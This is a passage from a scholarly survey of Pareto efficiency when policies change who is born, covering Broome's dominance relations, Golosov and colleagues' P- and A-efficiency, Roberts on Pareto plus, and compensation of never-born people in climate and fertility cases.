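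In the pure case, Ann and Ben are indifferent, while Cal, if he exists, presumably prefers his life to never having existed. Someone who denies that Cal would have been worse off if he had never existed can still accept this, because Pareto dominance depends on what people prefer, not on what is good for them. The remaining question is whose preferences count when the two states contain different people.

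### Three versions of dominance

Broome distinguishes three ways to extend Pareto dominance to a changing population.

- *Dominance from above*: state A dominates state B if at least one person who exists in A prefers A to B, and no one who exists in A prefers B to A.
- *Dominance from below*: A dominates B if at least one person who exists in B prefers A to B, and no one who exists in B prefers B to A.
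- *Narrow dominance*: A dominates B if at least one person who exists in both prefers A to B, and no one who exists in both prefers B to A.

Because a person's preferences could differ between the two states, Broome uses the preferences people have in A for dominance from above and those they have in B for dominance from below. Narrow dominance requires that someone prefer A in both states and that no one prefer B in either.

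In the pure case, Ann and Ben are indifferent between the two states, and Cal prefers the one in which he exists. That state therefore dominates from above, which makes the state without him inefficient under that version. The state with Cal doesn't dominate from below or narrowly, because those versions count only Ann's and Ben's preferences. The state without Cal doesn't dominate under any version, because nobody prefers it.

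Dominance from above is less favorable to Cal when existing people have something to gain. Suppose that in the mixed case Ann goes ahead and pays Ben 10, so that both of them gain. The project then dominates from above, because Ann and Ben are the only people who exist if it goes ahead. It also dominates narrowly. It doesn't dominate from below, because that test includes Cal, who exists if Ann holds back and prefers that outcome. Dominance from above counts Cal's preference in favor of an outcome in which he exists but not against one in which he doesn't, and dominance from below does the reverse.

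A worse defect of dominance from above is that two states can dominate each other. In the earlier example, Dora dies young under the risky energy policy, and Eli would have lived in her place under the safe one. If everyone else is indifferent, each policy dominates the other from above, because Dora prefers the risky policy and Eli prefers the safe one. Any two states dominate each other in this way if everyone in each prefers the state they are in.

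Dominance from below can have the same problem if people would rather not exist. Suppose each of two states contains one miserable person, a different one in each, and both wish they had never been born. Each state then dominates the other from below. Broome thinks such reversals may be rare, because people adapt to their circumstances and tend to favour the state they are in. But he would prefer not to base a definition of efficiency on a contingent fact about psychology, and he doesn't know how to use adaptation to rule out longer cycles.

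Even if adaptation made dominance from below coherent, it would not restore the link between externalities and inefficiency. An externality normally makes a state inefficient because some rearrangement would Pareto dominate it. But a rearrangement that reduces pollution will also change who is born. Someone in the polluted world who would have preferred cleaner air may not exist in the cleaner world, and so may not prefer it. The polluted world can therefore be efficient from below, even though the pollution is a textbook externality.

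### A cycle of improvements

As long as people's preferences stay the same, two states cannot narrowly dominate each other, but three states can narrowly dominate one another in a cycle. Broome's example has three possible people, only two of whom exist in each state. The letters e and f stand for kinds of life, and everyone who exists prefers f to e. Ω means that the person doesn't exist.

| State | First person | Second person | Third person |
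|---|---|---|---|
| R | e | f | Ω |
| S | Ω | e | f |
| T | f | Ω | e |

Only the second person exists in both R and S, and that person prefers R, so R dominates S. Only the third person exists in both S and T, and that person prefers S, so S dominates T. Only the first person exists in both T and R, and that person prefers T, so T dominates R.

If R, S and T are the only options, none is efficient, so a government that wanted an efficient outcome could not choose one. It could move from S to R, R to T and T back to S, making an improvement at every step, and end up where it started. These moves gain nothing, since every state contains one life of kind e and one of kind f.

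The cycle requires each comparison to depend on a different person. Suppose Ann exists in all three states. She would block any step to a state she likes less, so the cycle remains only if she is indifferent between R, S and T. Cycles are therefore less of a threat when some people exist whatever we choose and care which option we take. But Ann's presence wouldn't help if a policy affected only distant generations and she had no views about them.

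Changing preferences can also produce cycles, even when the population is fixed. Broome describes a single person whose preferences depend on which state she is in. In A she ranks the options C, A, B; in B she ranks them A, B, C; and in C she ranks them B, C, A. She prefers A to B whether she is in A or B, B to C whether she is in B or C, and C to A whether she is in C or A. Both examples violate the assumption of ordinary welfare economics that one fixed group of people with one fixed set of preferences makes every comparison.

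### P-efficiency and A-efficiency

Golosov and colleagues propose two definitions of Pareto efficiency, which differ in how they treat people who are never born. Their model begins with an initial generation that exists whatever happens. A fertility plan f specifies how many children each person has, and a consumption plan x specifies what each person consumes. The set P contains all potential people, meaning everyone whom some fertility plan would bring into existence, and I(f) contains those born under f. Person i's utility is uᵢ(f, x).

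- An allocation (f, x) is *P-efficient* if there is no feasible alternative (f′, x′) such that uᵢ(f′, x′) ≥ uᵢ(f, x) for every i in P, with a strict inequality for at least one of them.
- It is *A-efficient* if there is no feasible alternative (f′, x′) such that uᵢ(f′, x′) ≥ uᵢ(f, x) for every i in both I(f) and I(f′), with a strict inequality for at least one of them.

P-efficiency (P for populations) treats the unborn like everyone else and gives them a utility even in allocations where they don't exist. A-efficiency (A for alive) compares only people who are alive in both allocations. Narrow dominance compares the same people, and the two relations coincide when each person's preferences are stable. The full definitions also include a production plan.

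The table applies each kind of dominance to the two examples. In the mixed case Ann pays Ben 10 if she goes ahead, and never existing has a utility of 0.

| | Pure case | Mixed case with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance from above | Cal's existence dominates | Project dominates |
| Dominance from below | Neither dominates | Neither dominates |
| Narrow dominance and A-dominance | Neither dominates | Project dominates |
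| P-dominance | Cal's existence dominates | Neither dominates |

P-dominance is the only one of these relations under which Cal can both support his existence and object to being left out. If the options in the table are the only ones, holding back in the mixed case is P-efficient but A-inefficient. Going ahead with the payment is also P-efficient, since Ann and Ben object to giving it up. We therefore can't use P-efficiency to choose between the two.

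Models of fertility already contain a familiar externality, in which a parent's utility depends on what the children consume. Golosov and colleagues describe a further and more subtle externality in the treatment of potential children. The choices open to a potential child depend on what other people do, and if the parent decides against having the child, the child has "effectively no choices".

This is probably the closest that formal economics comes to making Cal a victim. It doesn't refute the argument that he can't be one, because it assumes that a potential child is an agent with a set of choices that can be larger or smaller. Someone who accepts premise 3 will reply that if Cal is never born, there is no Cal to have a set of choices, even an empty one. Golosov and colleagues don't claim to have shown that he loses anything. They take no position on how to evaluate the utility of the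 unborn, which they consider well beyond the scope of their paper.

### Why several family sizes can be efficient

A-efficiency doesn't count children who are never born, but Golosov and colleagues use an example to show that it isn't quite the same as doing what the parents want.

A parent has 100 units of a good, and raising each child takes 24 units. The family can divide the rest among its members. Each person gets utility √c from consuming c units, and the parent's total utility is the sum of √c over the whole family.

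| Children | Left to consume | Equal share each | Parent's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 76 | 38 | 12.33 |
| 2 | 52 | 17.33 | 12.49 |

Golosov and colleagues print the last figure as 12.48. The parent likes having two children best, and that allocation is A-efficient. The allocation with no children is not A-efficient, because the parent would rather have one child and is the only person who exists in both allocations.

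One child with an equal share is also A-efficient, even though the parent would be happier with two. The only child consumes 38 and also exists in the two-child family, so an allocation with two children can dominate only if the first child still gets at least 38. After paying 48 to raise both children, the parent would then have 14 left for herself and the second child. If they get 7 each, her total utility is √38 + 2√7, or 11.46, which is less than the 12.33 she gets with one child. She therefore prefers to have a second child only if the first consumes less than 38, which would make the first child worse off.

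So at least two family sizes are A-efficient, for the same reason that many ways of dividing a cake are efficient. Two people who both exist disagree, and efficiency doesn't settle disagreements about distribution. The second child's own interest in being born doesn't affect the result.

### The preferences of people who are never born

To apply P-efficiency, we have to assign a utility to never existing. We can sometimes infer living people's preferences from their choices, but someone who is never born makes no choices. Golosov and colleagues acknowledge that any figure will be arbitrary, but they point out in a footnote that economists can't observe the preferences of future generations either, and routinely assume them anyway. This reply is fair but limited, because somebody can eventually find out if we guess wrongly about people who will live in 2100, while no later evidence could correct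 a guess about Cal.

The value assigned to never existing can reverse the results. In another example, each child is born with a fixed endowment that can't be shared, and the parent has a favourite number of children. If life with that endowment is better than never existing, every family size from the parent's favourite up to the biological maximum is P-efficient. If it is worse, every size from zero up to the favourite is P-efficient. The parent's favourite is the only A-efficient size in both cases.

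If we make the natural assumption that being alive is always better than never existing, no population can be too large by the standard of P-efficiency. Any smaller population would leave out somebody who exists in the larger one, and that person would be worse off, so the smaller population can't dominate. If the parent with 100 units had four children, they would use up 96 units and leave each of the five family members with 0.8. The parent's total utility would be about 4.5, less than half of what she would have with no children. Yet the allocation is P-efficient, because any change that made her better off would take consumption from a child or leave one unborn.

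Pollution further widens the difference between the two standards. In *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"* (2007), Golosov and colleagues model two generations in which pollution from the younger generation's production harms all its members. Each additional child adds to the pollution and makes the others slightly worse off. Among allocations that treat members of a generation alike, exactly one population size is A-efficient. Above that size, a smaller population would be better for the parents and for the children who would be born either way. P-efficiency permits that size and larger ones, as long as life remains worth having, because a reduction would make the children left out worse off.

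Parents in this model have too many children by the A-efficient standard, since each ignores the harm that their children's pollution does to other families. Reaching the A-efficient population size requires taxing both children and the polluting consumption. Both taxes correct for harms to people who exist anyway. If we also count the unborn, the right policy may be to subsidize children rather than tax them.

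Crowding does not make fertility inefficient by either standard. More people may drive up the price of land, but sellers gain what buyers lose. Golosov and colleagues prove that if each family uses its resources efficiently, all families face the same prices, and no family affects another except through prices, then the resulting population is both A-efficient and P-efficient. Although P-efficiency counts every potential child, such parents never have too few children by that standard, because another child would make somebody in the family worse off, and one person's loss is enough to prevent Pareto dominance.

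This limits how much difference counting Cal makes. In the pure case, his existence P-dominates his absence, but only because Ann and Ben are exactly indifferent. If Ann would gain a single unit from his absence, neither state would dominate the other, however good his life would be. Golosov and colleagues give a similar example, in which a parent is exactly indifferent about having a child who would be glad to exist, so having no child is A-efficient but not P-efficient. They show that such cases are rare, and that under fairly mild assumptions every A-efficient allocation is either P-efficient or extremely close to one that is.

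Extinction can be efficient by both standards. Golosov and colleagues remark that without altruism, or some other benefit from children, nobody in their model would have children and the world would end after the first generation. If raising children takes resources and the children can't compensate their parents, that outcome is A-efficient because it is best for the only people who exist in every allocation. It is also P-efficient, since any birth would make a parent worse off. Survival is A-inefficient in this case but can be P-efficient. Both standards give little support to the view that extinction would be terrible even if everyone alive preferred it.

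### Children who can be replaced

Cycles are a fairly minor defect of A-efficiency. Because the initial generation exists in every allocation, any allocation that is uniquely best for its members, on some weighting of their utilities, must be A-efficient. Cycles can leave no A-efficient allocation only when allocations tie for best, and Golosov and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in people's utility functions will break the tie.

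More troublingly, A-efficiency counts unborn children only through other people's concern for them. A parent may want a child, or a sister may want a brother, and their utilities will reflect this, but the comparison leaves out what the child would think of being born. Golosov and colleagues see this as an advantage because it avoids guesswork about the preferences of the unborn. But if all existing people were slightly irritated by the thought of successors, A-efficiency would require them to have none.

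The interests of children who are born can also disappear. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, noticed that the result about the one-child family depends on how we identify a child. Golosov and colleagues identify children by birth order, so a couple's first child is the same person whenever that child is born. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues imagine a couple who would like two children, Alex and Robin, but have only Alex, born in November 2018. If we identify children by birth order, Alex would also exist in the two-child family and would object to sharing the inheritance.

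If we identify children by date of birth, as the non-identity problem suggests we should, the couple could have had two children at other times. Neither would be the Alex born in November 2018, whose preferences would therefore not count. In the numerical example, the two-child family would then dominate the one-child family, because only the parent exists in both, and she gets 12.49 with two children and 12.33 with one.

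Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove a general version of this. If parents can choose when to have children, and have long enough to do it, every A-efficient allocation maximises the utility of the founder of the family line. This is because whenever a descendant uses resources for some other purpose, the founder could have had a different descendant who didn't. In their model, if people care only about a limited number of generations after them, A-efficiency requires the economy to eventually collapse.

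Identifying children by birth order protects the eldest but not the youngest. A-efficiency then requires the youngest in every family to devote nearly all their income to their parents' utility. Adding people counts as an improvement whenever it benefits those who would have existed anyway, whatever the new people's lives are like. Besides ignoring people who are never born, the criterion ignores the living conditions of anyone who is born but would not have existed in the starting allocation. Dora would not count in a comparison between the two energy policies, even though she is the one who dies in the leak.

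Pérez-Nievas and colleagues suggest two repairs. The first, which they call Millian efficiency, compares only allocations that treat everyone in a generation alike, so that parents can't gain by having an extra child and giving it almost nothing. The second keeps P-efficiency but lets the utility of a child who is never born depend on how well its living siblings do. An additional child might then count as an improvement only if it is at least as well off as the average sibling. Under certain conditions, the two repairs lead to the same allocations. The second is a sensible way to avoid inventing a utility level for never existing, but it makes the value of a child's life depend on how well its siblings are doing.

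Researchers studying falling birth rates have not settled which standard to use. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt found in 2014 that fertility is A-inefficient when parents would like to take resources from their children but can't, which raises the question of who has a right to a child's income. In *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, Pérez-Nievas (2023) reexamined whether birth rates are inefficiently low, using P-efficiency instead.

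### Pareto plus

If never existing has a utility of 0 and every life actually lived has a higher utility, P-efficiency satisfies a principle that Partha Dasgupta named Pareto plus. Under this principle, adding a person with a good life makes an outcome better if all else stays the same. In the pure case, this implies that the outcome with Cal is better. Ordinary Pareto comparisons don't imply this, because they cover only a fixed group of people.

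Roberts rejects the principle in another chapter of the collection edited by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen, partly for a practical reason. Suppose everyone is at 10. If adding another person at 10 would make things better, it is hard to deny that it would still do so if it lowered one existing person from 10 to 9. She fears that people who hear such an argument will think climate action means sacrificing themselves and their descendants to create ever more people, and will refuse to do anything.

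This may be good advice about how to argue for climate policy, but it doesn't show that Pareto plus is false. Roberts says she would have nothing more to add if the principle and its extension were true. The extension also requires that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, an assumption that Pareto criteria avoid. P-dominance ranks the outcome with the extra person higher when nobody loses, but doesn't rank the two outcomes when somebody drops from 10 to 9.

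Her philosophical case is mostly replies to arguments for the principle. Some of them rely on the view described earlier, that a loss counts only in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists. Roberts builds this view into her existence condition, under which one outcome is worse than another only if somebody who exists in the worse one could have been better off in some available outcome. If Cal never exists in the pure case, Ann and Ben have all they could have had, so that outcome isn't worse.

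The most interesting argument she answers starts from the weaker principle that adding someone with a good life doesn't make things worse. She adapts a case of Broome's in which everyone else has a welfare level of 5 in every outcome.

| | Everyone else | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 5 | never exists |
| Outcome 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Outcome 3 | 5 | 10 |

The weaker principle implies that outcomes 2 and 3 are at least as good as outcome 1. The existence condition implies that outcome 1 is at least as good as each of them, because nobody in it could have been better off. So all three are equally good. But outcome 3 is better for Jamie than outcome 2 and worse for no one, so it must be better than outcome 2. We therefore have to reject at least one of these principles, and if we reject the existence condition, we seem to be left with Pareto plus.

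Roberts gives up the weaker principle instead. She holds that outcome 2 is worse than outcome 1 because Jamie could have had 10, and that the two would have been equally good if a life at 10 had not been possible. This seems to make the ranking of two outcomes depend on a third that nobody chooses. She replies that an outcome's identity depends partly on the available alternatives, so an outcome in which Jamie could have had 10 differs from one in which he couldn't. Her view is then consistent, but we can no longer compare two outcomes by looking only at who lives in them and how well off they are.

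We can avoid the contradiction without accepting Pareto plus or saying that creating Jamie at 5 makes things worse. The argument relies on inferring that outcome 2 is at least as good as outcome 1 because it is not worse. That follows only if we can rank every pair of outcomes, and A-dominance leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks outcome 3 above outcome 2, because Jamie exists in both and prefers outcome 3, but it doesn't rank outcome 1 against either. We therefore can't say whether creating Jamie is better than, worse than or as good as not creating him.

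Roberts also considers an argument from chances. A woman can take a fertility pill, which gives Harry a one in ten chance of existing with a wellbeing of 8, or an aspirin, which gives him a one in ten thousand chance of existing with a wellbeing of 10. If she takes the pill and Harry exists at 8, he could have been better off, but it's hard to believe that she did anything wrong. His much better chance of existing seems to justify her choice, and a defender of Pareto plus can say that this is because existing is good. Roberts agrees that the better chance makes the choice permissible but denies that Harry's existence makes the outcome better.

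Roberts accepts that her view has other drawbacks. Suppose we can create Pia at welfare level 5, Quinn at 5 or Quinn at 10, and Pia can't have more than 5. On Roberts's view, creating Pia is exactly as good as creating Quinn at 10, because neither of them could have been better off. Creating Quinn at 10 is better than creating Quinn at 5. So creating Pia at 5 is better than creating Quinn at 5, although each outcome contains one person at the same welfare level. It is easy to agree that Quinn at 5 would have a complaint and Pia wouldn't, but much harder to agree that a world with Pia at 5 is as good as a world with Quinn at 10.

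## Whether a cost to possible people can be priced or compensated

Economists' two standard remedies for an externality are to charge the decision-maker for the cost and to have those who gain compensate those who lose. If Ann's project prevents Cal from existing, it is hard to say how anyone could set the price, and harder to say who could receive the compensation.

### Four lessons from the ordinary theory

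Broome, in *Efficiency and future generations*, starts from four lessons that economics teaches about externalities when the population is fixed.

1. Except in unusual circumstances, an economy that contains an externality is inefficient.
2. Some efficient state Pareto dominates it, so it is possible to remove the inefficiency completely without leaving anyone in a state they like less.
3. Internalising the externality removes the inefficiency it causes, even if the victims receive none of the money.
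4. Internalising it with suitable transfers can lead to an efficient state that dominates the original one.

The bar illustrates all four. The noisy night is inefficient, and the quiet night with a payment of 35 is an efficient state that dominates it. The charge of 40 also makes the owner close on time, but on its own it leaves him without the 30 he would have earned from the music. If the tenant pays him 35 as well, they each end up 5 ahead.

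The first lesson is less secure than the others. In *Appendix to 'Efficiency and future generations'*, Broome says he knows of no general theorem that supports it. For example, pollution might come in indivisible lumps, and removing the last lump might cost the polluter more than it benefits everyone else. An externality also causes Pareto inefficiency only if compensating transfers are possible. If the tenant could not pay the owner, a quiet night would leave the owner worse off, so the noisy night would be efficient.

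This condition seems to rule out compensation from people who are not yet born. Broome answers that lives overlap, so a young person can give goods to an old person today, and someone younger still can repay the first giver decades later. By repeating this, people can pass payments back across many generations. Without such transfers, he says, an externality between generations would not be Pareto inefficient.

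Broome argues, crediting the economist Duncan Foley, that the inefficiency caused by emissions can be corrected without anyone making a sacrifice. We are leaving our successors a polluted atmosphere, but also buildings, machinery and other capital. They would prefer less capital and a cleaner atmosphere. We could give them that by moving investment from conventional capital to green technology, without reducing our own consumption. Broome doesn't claim that this would be the best response, or that it would correct the injustice of past emissions. He recommends it because governments have spent decades refusing to ask for sacrifices.

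### Why the lessons fail when policy changes who is born

The first lesson fails because cutting pollution changes who is born, so a polluted world can be efficient from below, as the previous section explained.

The usual argument for the second lesson starts with an inefficient state, moves to one that dominates it, and continues until nothing dominates the state reached. Broome proves the lesson rigorously by taking all the feasible states that nobody likes less than the original and picking the one with the highest total utility. Both arguments require the same people to exist in every state. If different people exist in different states, the sequence in the usual argument can go round in a cycle like the one between R, S and T, and never reach an efficient state.

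Pricing depends on how we measure the external cost. Kelleher (2015) points out in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?* that the no-sacrifice argument works only if we measure the cost of pollution by what its victims would pay to avoid it, and the benefit by what polluters would demand for stopping. Suppose someone makes vitamins at home that lengthen his life, but the fumes shorten his neighbour's life by more. Measured in years of life, the cost exceeds the benefit. But the neighbour may not be willing or able to pay him enough to stop, so there may be no way to stop him that leaves both of them better off.

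When a policy affects several generations, we have to decide whose willingness to pay to count. Kelleher considers the people who will live two centuries from now if emissions continue as usual. If they are glad to be alive, they would pay nothing for a policy that would have prevented their existence. If only their preferences count, there may be no inefficiency, and the no-sacrifice argument then implies that there is no climate problem either. He concludes that climate change is a larger problem than the inefficiency economists can measure.

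We could instead count the people who would exist if we cut emissions. They would pay a good deal for that policy. But as soon as we adopted it, the people who would exist if we didn't cut emissions would want us to change back. Kelleher concludes that Pareto comparisons can't rank the two policies. The fourth lesson fails for a related reason, because a transfer can't compensate someone who exists only in the state we have left behind.

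Kelleher has his own argument that no sacrifice is necessary. He finds it plausible that a policy cannot make someone who doesn't yet exist worse off by ensuring that they never exist. If so, we could cut emissions, compensate ourselves from the resources we would otherwise have left behind, and make nobody worse off.

This is close to premise 3 of the argument about Cal, and it proves more than Kelleher needs. If Ann pays Ben 10 and goes ahead, nobody is worse off then either, so her project would be free of sacrifice in the same sense, even though it leaves no future. Kelleher recognises that his argument doesn't explain why climate change is a serious problem. He explains this by saying that we have duties to make the future good, even when nobody would be worse off if we neglected them.

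Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, makes more practical objections. People often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Someone who has just bought a house for £350,000, the most they would have paid, will probably want more than that if the government decides to demolish it. Cutting emissions means giving things up, so the compensation has to match the higher amount. It also has to consist of things people want that don't themselves cause emissions, so a tax cut does little to compensate someone who can no longer fly and finds nothing else worth buying.

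These objections show that economic theory can't establish that compensation would be enough, though they don't show that it would fall short. Foley's model contains only present consumption, future consumption and two kinds of capital, and has no data on the question. Broome has continued to defend compensation, at least for people who exist. An abstract in Broome's (2024) *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* proposes fully compensating everyone a carbon tax would harm, including owners and workers in the fossil fuel industries, and financing this partly with public debt.

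### Constrained efficiency

Kelleher and Lawlor were responding to Broome's earlier book, *Climate Matters*. In the later paper, Broome accepts that the non-identity problem undermines the four lessons and tries to rescue them by redefining efficiency.

He first considers comparing worlds by how well off their inhabitants are, whoever they are. One world would dominate another if we could pair their inhabitants so that nobody in the first was worse off than their partner in the second, and somebody was better off. But how well off people are depends partly on their nature. A cleaner world might contain some people who are miserable by temperament. It would then not dominate the polluted world, even though pollution makes life worse. The pairing is also impossible if the two worlds contain different numbers of people.

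Broome therefore looks at the resources available to future people instead of their welfare or preferences. He uses "present people" for everyone who exists whichever option we choose, including those not yet born, and "future people" for everyone else. In the simplest version of his definition, state A dominates state B if two conditions hold:

- A Pareto dominates B when we count only present people.
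- The total amount of every good that goes to future people is no lower in A than in B.

The second condition compares totals for groups that may have different members and different sizes. To find these totals, we add up what everyone eats of a good such as rice, but we count something everybody shares, such as the state of the atmosphere, only once.

This kind of dominance can't form a cycle, because the same present people make every comparison. It also restores the first lesson for externalities that harm some present people. Present people can pay one another to reduce emissions and still leave the future the same goods as before and a cleaner atmosphere.

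But Broome thinks the main inefficiency of climate change lies in the mix of goods we leave to later generations. A world with slightly less machinery and a much cleaner atmosphere fails the simple test because it contains less of one good. He therefore replaces the second condition with a more flexible one: future people must get resources at least as beneficial as those in the original state. The resulting relation is constrained dominance, and a state is constrained efficient if no possible state dominates it in this way.

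Broome leaves the meaning of "beneficial" open at first. It can be defined by the preferences of the future people in the original state. A bundle of goods is then beneficial enough if someone could divide it among those people without giving any of them a share they liked less. It doesn't matter that they won't all exist to receive their shares.

| Lesson | When it holds for constrained efficiency |
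|---|---|
| Externalities cause inefficiency | However we define "beneficial", if present people bear some of the cost |
| An efficient state dominates the inefficient one | Proved only for the simple version; otherwise we can get as close to efficiency as we like |
| Pricing removes the inefficiency | If future people's preferences define "beneficial" |
| Pricing with transfers can avoid a sacrifice | Under the same condition, if an efficient dominating state exists and production and preferences meet a technical requirement called convexity |

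The guarantee in the last row is much weaker than in the ordinary theory, because now only present people are sure to avoid a sacrifice. Broome says that after a constrained improvement, every future person might be worse off than future people would have been without it. Suppose two future people would each have consumed 50, and a policy leads instead to five future people who share 110 equally. The total rises from 100 to 110, so the resource condition is met, but each person has only 22. The condition would also hold if a single future person consumed all 110, because it protects only the total amount that future people consume, not their number or their welfare.

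Using preferences to define "beneficial" causes a further difficulty, because the value of resources under the test depends on the preferences of the people in the original state, though different people may end up using them. A state can therefore be constrained efficient even though everyone who would live in some other state would prefer it. In practice, we also have to guess what any of these people will want.

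Broome suggests that further assumptions, perhaps about how policy affects population growth, could yield stronger conclusions. We could also give up on efficiency and try to make the world as good as possible. That would require a theory of the value of adding people, on which philosophers have reached no consensus. It would also require sacrifices that present people have so far refused to make.

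His repair answers Kelleher's complaint that the verdict changes with each possible population, because only present people's preferences decide which state dominates. But this means giving up any guarantee about how future people's lives will go.

### Ann's project and the resource condition

Broome developed constrained efficiency for climate change and doesn't discuss choices like Ann's, so the application that follows is not his. Suppose each number in the mixed case is the amount of a single good that a person consumes. Ann and Ben are present people in Broome's sense, and Cal is a future person.

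If Ann goes ahead and pays Ben 10, she has 60 and he has 55. Both prefer this to the 50 they would have if she held back, so the first condition is met. But future people consume 60 if Ann holds back and nothing if she goes ahead. On any sensible account of "beneficial", consuming nothing isn't at least as good as consuming 60, so the project doesn't constrained-dominate refusal.

Refusal doesn't dominate the project either, because Ann and Ben both prefer the project. If the project and refusal are the only options, each is constrained efficient, so the project isn't inefficient even though we can't recommend it as an improvement.

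This seems better than A-efficiency, which counts only people alive in both states and so approves the project. It also avoids guessing what Cal would think of never existing. But Cal's absence matters here only because nobody consumes his 60. If Ann's project led to the birth of somebody else, Dan, who consumed 60 in Cal's place, the project would pass the test even if Dan were miserable. The resource condition doesn't make Cal a victim, because it protects a quantity of goods regardless of who uses them.

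In the pure case, Ann and Ben are indifferent, so neither state dominates. Broome's results don't extend to that case, because he considers only externalities that impose some of their costs on present people. An extinction event would impose such costs, but the same theory would provide no objection to everyone choosing to have no more children, provided nobody alive minded.

Extinction also conflicts with an assumption in the formal version of the theory. Broome assumes that if present people could consume certain amounts and leave certain goods behind, there is a possible state in which they do so and somebody uses those goods. He calls this plausible, and it is for climate policy, but in an extinction, machines and stores of grain could outlast everyone who might have used them.

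### What Cal would pay, and what Cal would accept

Economists can value a loss by asking what someone would pay to avoid it or accept as compensation for it. For Ben, both figures are 5. If Ann gives him 5, he has the 50 he would have had without the project.

Suppose Cal's life is worth living as long as he has more than zero. The most he would give up to exist is then just under 60. This figure makes some sense even if we accept premise 3, because once Cal exists he can say he would rather have his life with 40 than no life. But the figure doesn't measure a loss from never existing.

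The sum that Cal would accept never to exist would have to leave him as well off without a life as he would have been with one. Ann would have to pay it in the state where he never exists, so nobody would be there to receive it and no payment could be large enough. Someone who agrees to risk death for money can at least spend it beforehand or leave it to their family, but Cal has no time beforehand and no family of his own.

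A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose. If Cal counts as a loser, Ann's project fails, because she can't compensate him even hypothetically. The reverse change, from the project to refusal, passes, because Ann and Ben lose 15 between them and Cal could compensate them out of his 60.

Now suppose the project would give Ann 100 instead of 20. Refusing it would cost Ann and Ben 95 between them, which is more than Cal could pay, so refusal fails the test. The project fails too, because Cal still can't receive anything, so we can no longer use the test to tell which is better. If we deducted 60 from the project's net gain of 95, we would approve it by 35, but that assumes the right figure is what Cal would pay to exist. That figure treats existence as something Cal has to buy, while the amount he would accept to give it up treats existence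 as something he already owns and could sell, and neither seems to describe his position.

Ann could still be charged 60, payable to the government, since by the third lesson pricing an externality doesn't require giving the money to its victims. The lack of a recipient is therefore a problem for compensation but not for pricing. But we would need a reason to call the 60 a cost, and the best one may be that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

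### Parents and children who cannot make a contract

Cal might be able to compensate Ann for holding back, since he would exist if she did. They can't agree on this in advance, however. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013), in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, argue that a missing contract of this kind can make birth rates inefficiently low. (OLG stands for overlapping generations.)

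Their simplest example has two periods. Parents have goods only in the first period, when they can consume them, save them or spend them on raising children. In the second period the parents are old, and producing anything requires both savings, which serve as capital, and the labour of grown-up children. Parents in this example get no enjoyment from their children.

If children own everything they earn, nobody has children. A prospective parent would pay the full cost of a child and get nothing back, and one more worker would make no noticeable difference to the economy. Because everybody reasons this way, there are no workers in the second period, so people's savings produce nothing and they have nothing to live on in old age.

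The outcome is better if parents can claim part of their children's wages. For illustration, suppose each parent starts with 12 units and raising a child takes 1 unit. Output in the second period is √(K × L), where K is savings and L is the number of children per parent, and it is split equally between capital and labour. Parents have logarithmic utility, weigh consumption in the two periods equally, and can claim half of each child's wage.

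| | Children own their wages | Parents claim half |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's consumption in middle age | Up to 12 | 6 |
| Children | 0 | 2 |
| Savings | No return | 4 |
| Parent's consumption in old age | 0 | 2.12 |
| Each child's consumption | never exists | 0.35 |

With the claim, a unit spent on a child returns 0.35, the same as a unit saved. Parents are much better off, because having nothing in old age is disastrous for them. The children gain too if they would rather live on 0.35 than never exist.

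A private contract could compensate parents if children promised to repay the cost of raising them. But children can't sign before they are born, and afterwards they have no reason to. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt note that Coase's argument about bargaining therefore fails here. A bar owner and his tenant can reach an efficient agreement about the music whichever of them has the legal right to decide. Between parents and unborn children, efficiency depends on who owns the children's income, because the children can't bargain.

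In their full model, parents can enjoy having children and care about their children's welfare. The law sets a minimum transfer from parent to child as a share of the child's wage. If the minimum is minus 1, parents own everything their children earn, and if it is zero, children own their wages. Above zero, children have a claim on their parents' income. As long as parents care about their children's welfare, the outcome is both A-efficient and P-efficient if and only if no parents want to transfer less than the law allows.

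To prove that the outcome is inefficient when the legal minimum does hold parents back, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt imagine that one generation has slightly more children. Each additional child receives the extra output that they produce, but gives their parents slightly more than their siblings do. The siblings keep what they had. For a small increase in this payment, the parents' gain for each additional child is proportional to

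βu′(cᵒ) − Ψᵤu′(cᵐ)/n.

The first term is the value to parents of consuming more in old age. The second is what they lose because they care about their children, who now have less on average. Here n is the number of children, and Ψᵤ measures how much parents care about their children's average utility. The difference is positive exactly when parents would like to take more than the law allows. Earlier generations also gain, because they care about their descendants.

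This already proves that the original outcome is A-inefficient, without counting any loss to the children who were never born. Those children enter the proof only in the last step, which extends the result to P-efficiency. There, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt assume that being alive is always better than never existing, so the additional children have no objection to the change. The original outcome is inefficient because parents miss out on a gain. Someone who accepts premise 3 can therefore agree that there are too few children by the standard of A-efficiency, without thinking that anyone loses by never being born.

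Schoonbroodt and Tertilt don't recommend giving parents their children's income. They say this might lead to child abuse and be hard to enforce. It might also make later generations worse off, since they would lose income they now own. An ordinary state pension, which taxes workers to support the old, doesn't solve the problem either, because parents receive the same pension however many children they have and so ignore the taxes that another child would pay. The solution is to link pensions to the number of children people raise, or to subsidise births with public debt that the children later repay through taxes. France, for example, adds 10 percent to the pensions of people who have raised at least three children.

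A similar arrangement would change the verdict on Ann's project. Suppose she holds back, Cal is born, and he gives Ann 11 and Ben 6. Ann then has 61, Ben 56 and Cal 43. Ann and Ben both prefer this to the 60 and 55 they would have if she went ahead and paid Ben. Future people consume 43 instead of nothing, so this state constrained-dominates the project. It also dominates the project under A-efficiency and P-efficiency. Economists could now call the project inefficient without claiming that it harms Cal, because Ann and Ben could both have done better by letting him exist.

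But this objection to the project depends on what Cal can do for other people. If his 60 came from good health and a cheerful temperament, he would have nothing to hand over, and the objection would disappear even though his life was just as good. It would also disappear if he lived too late for any payment to reach Ann.

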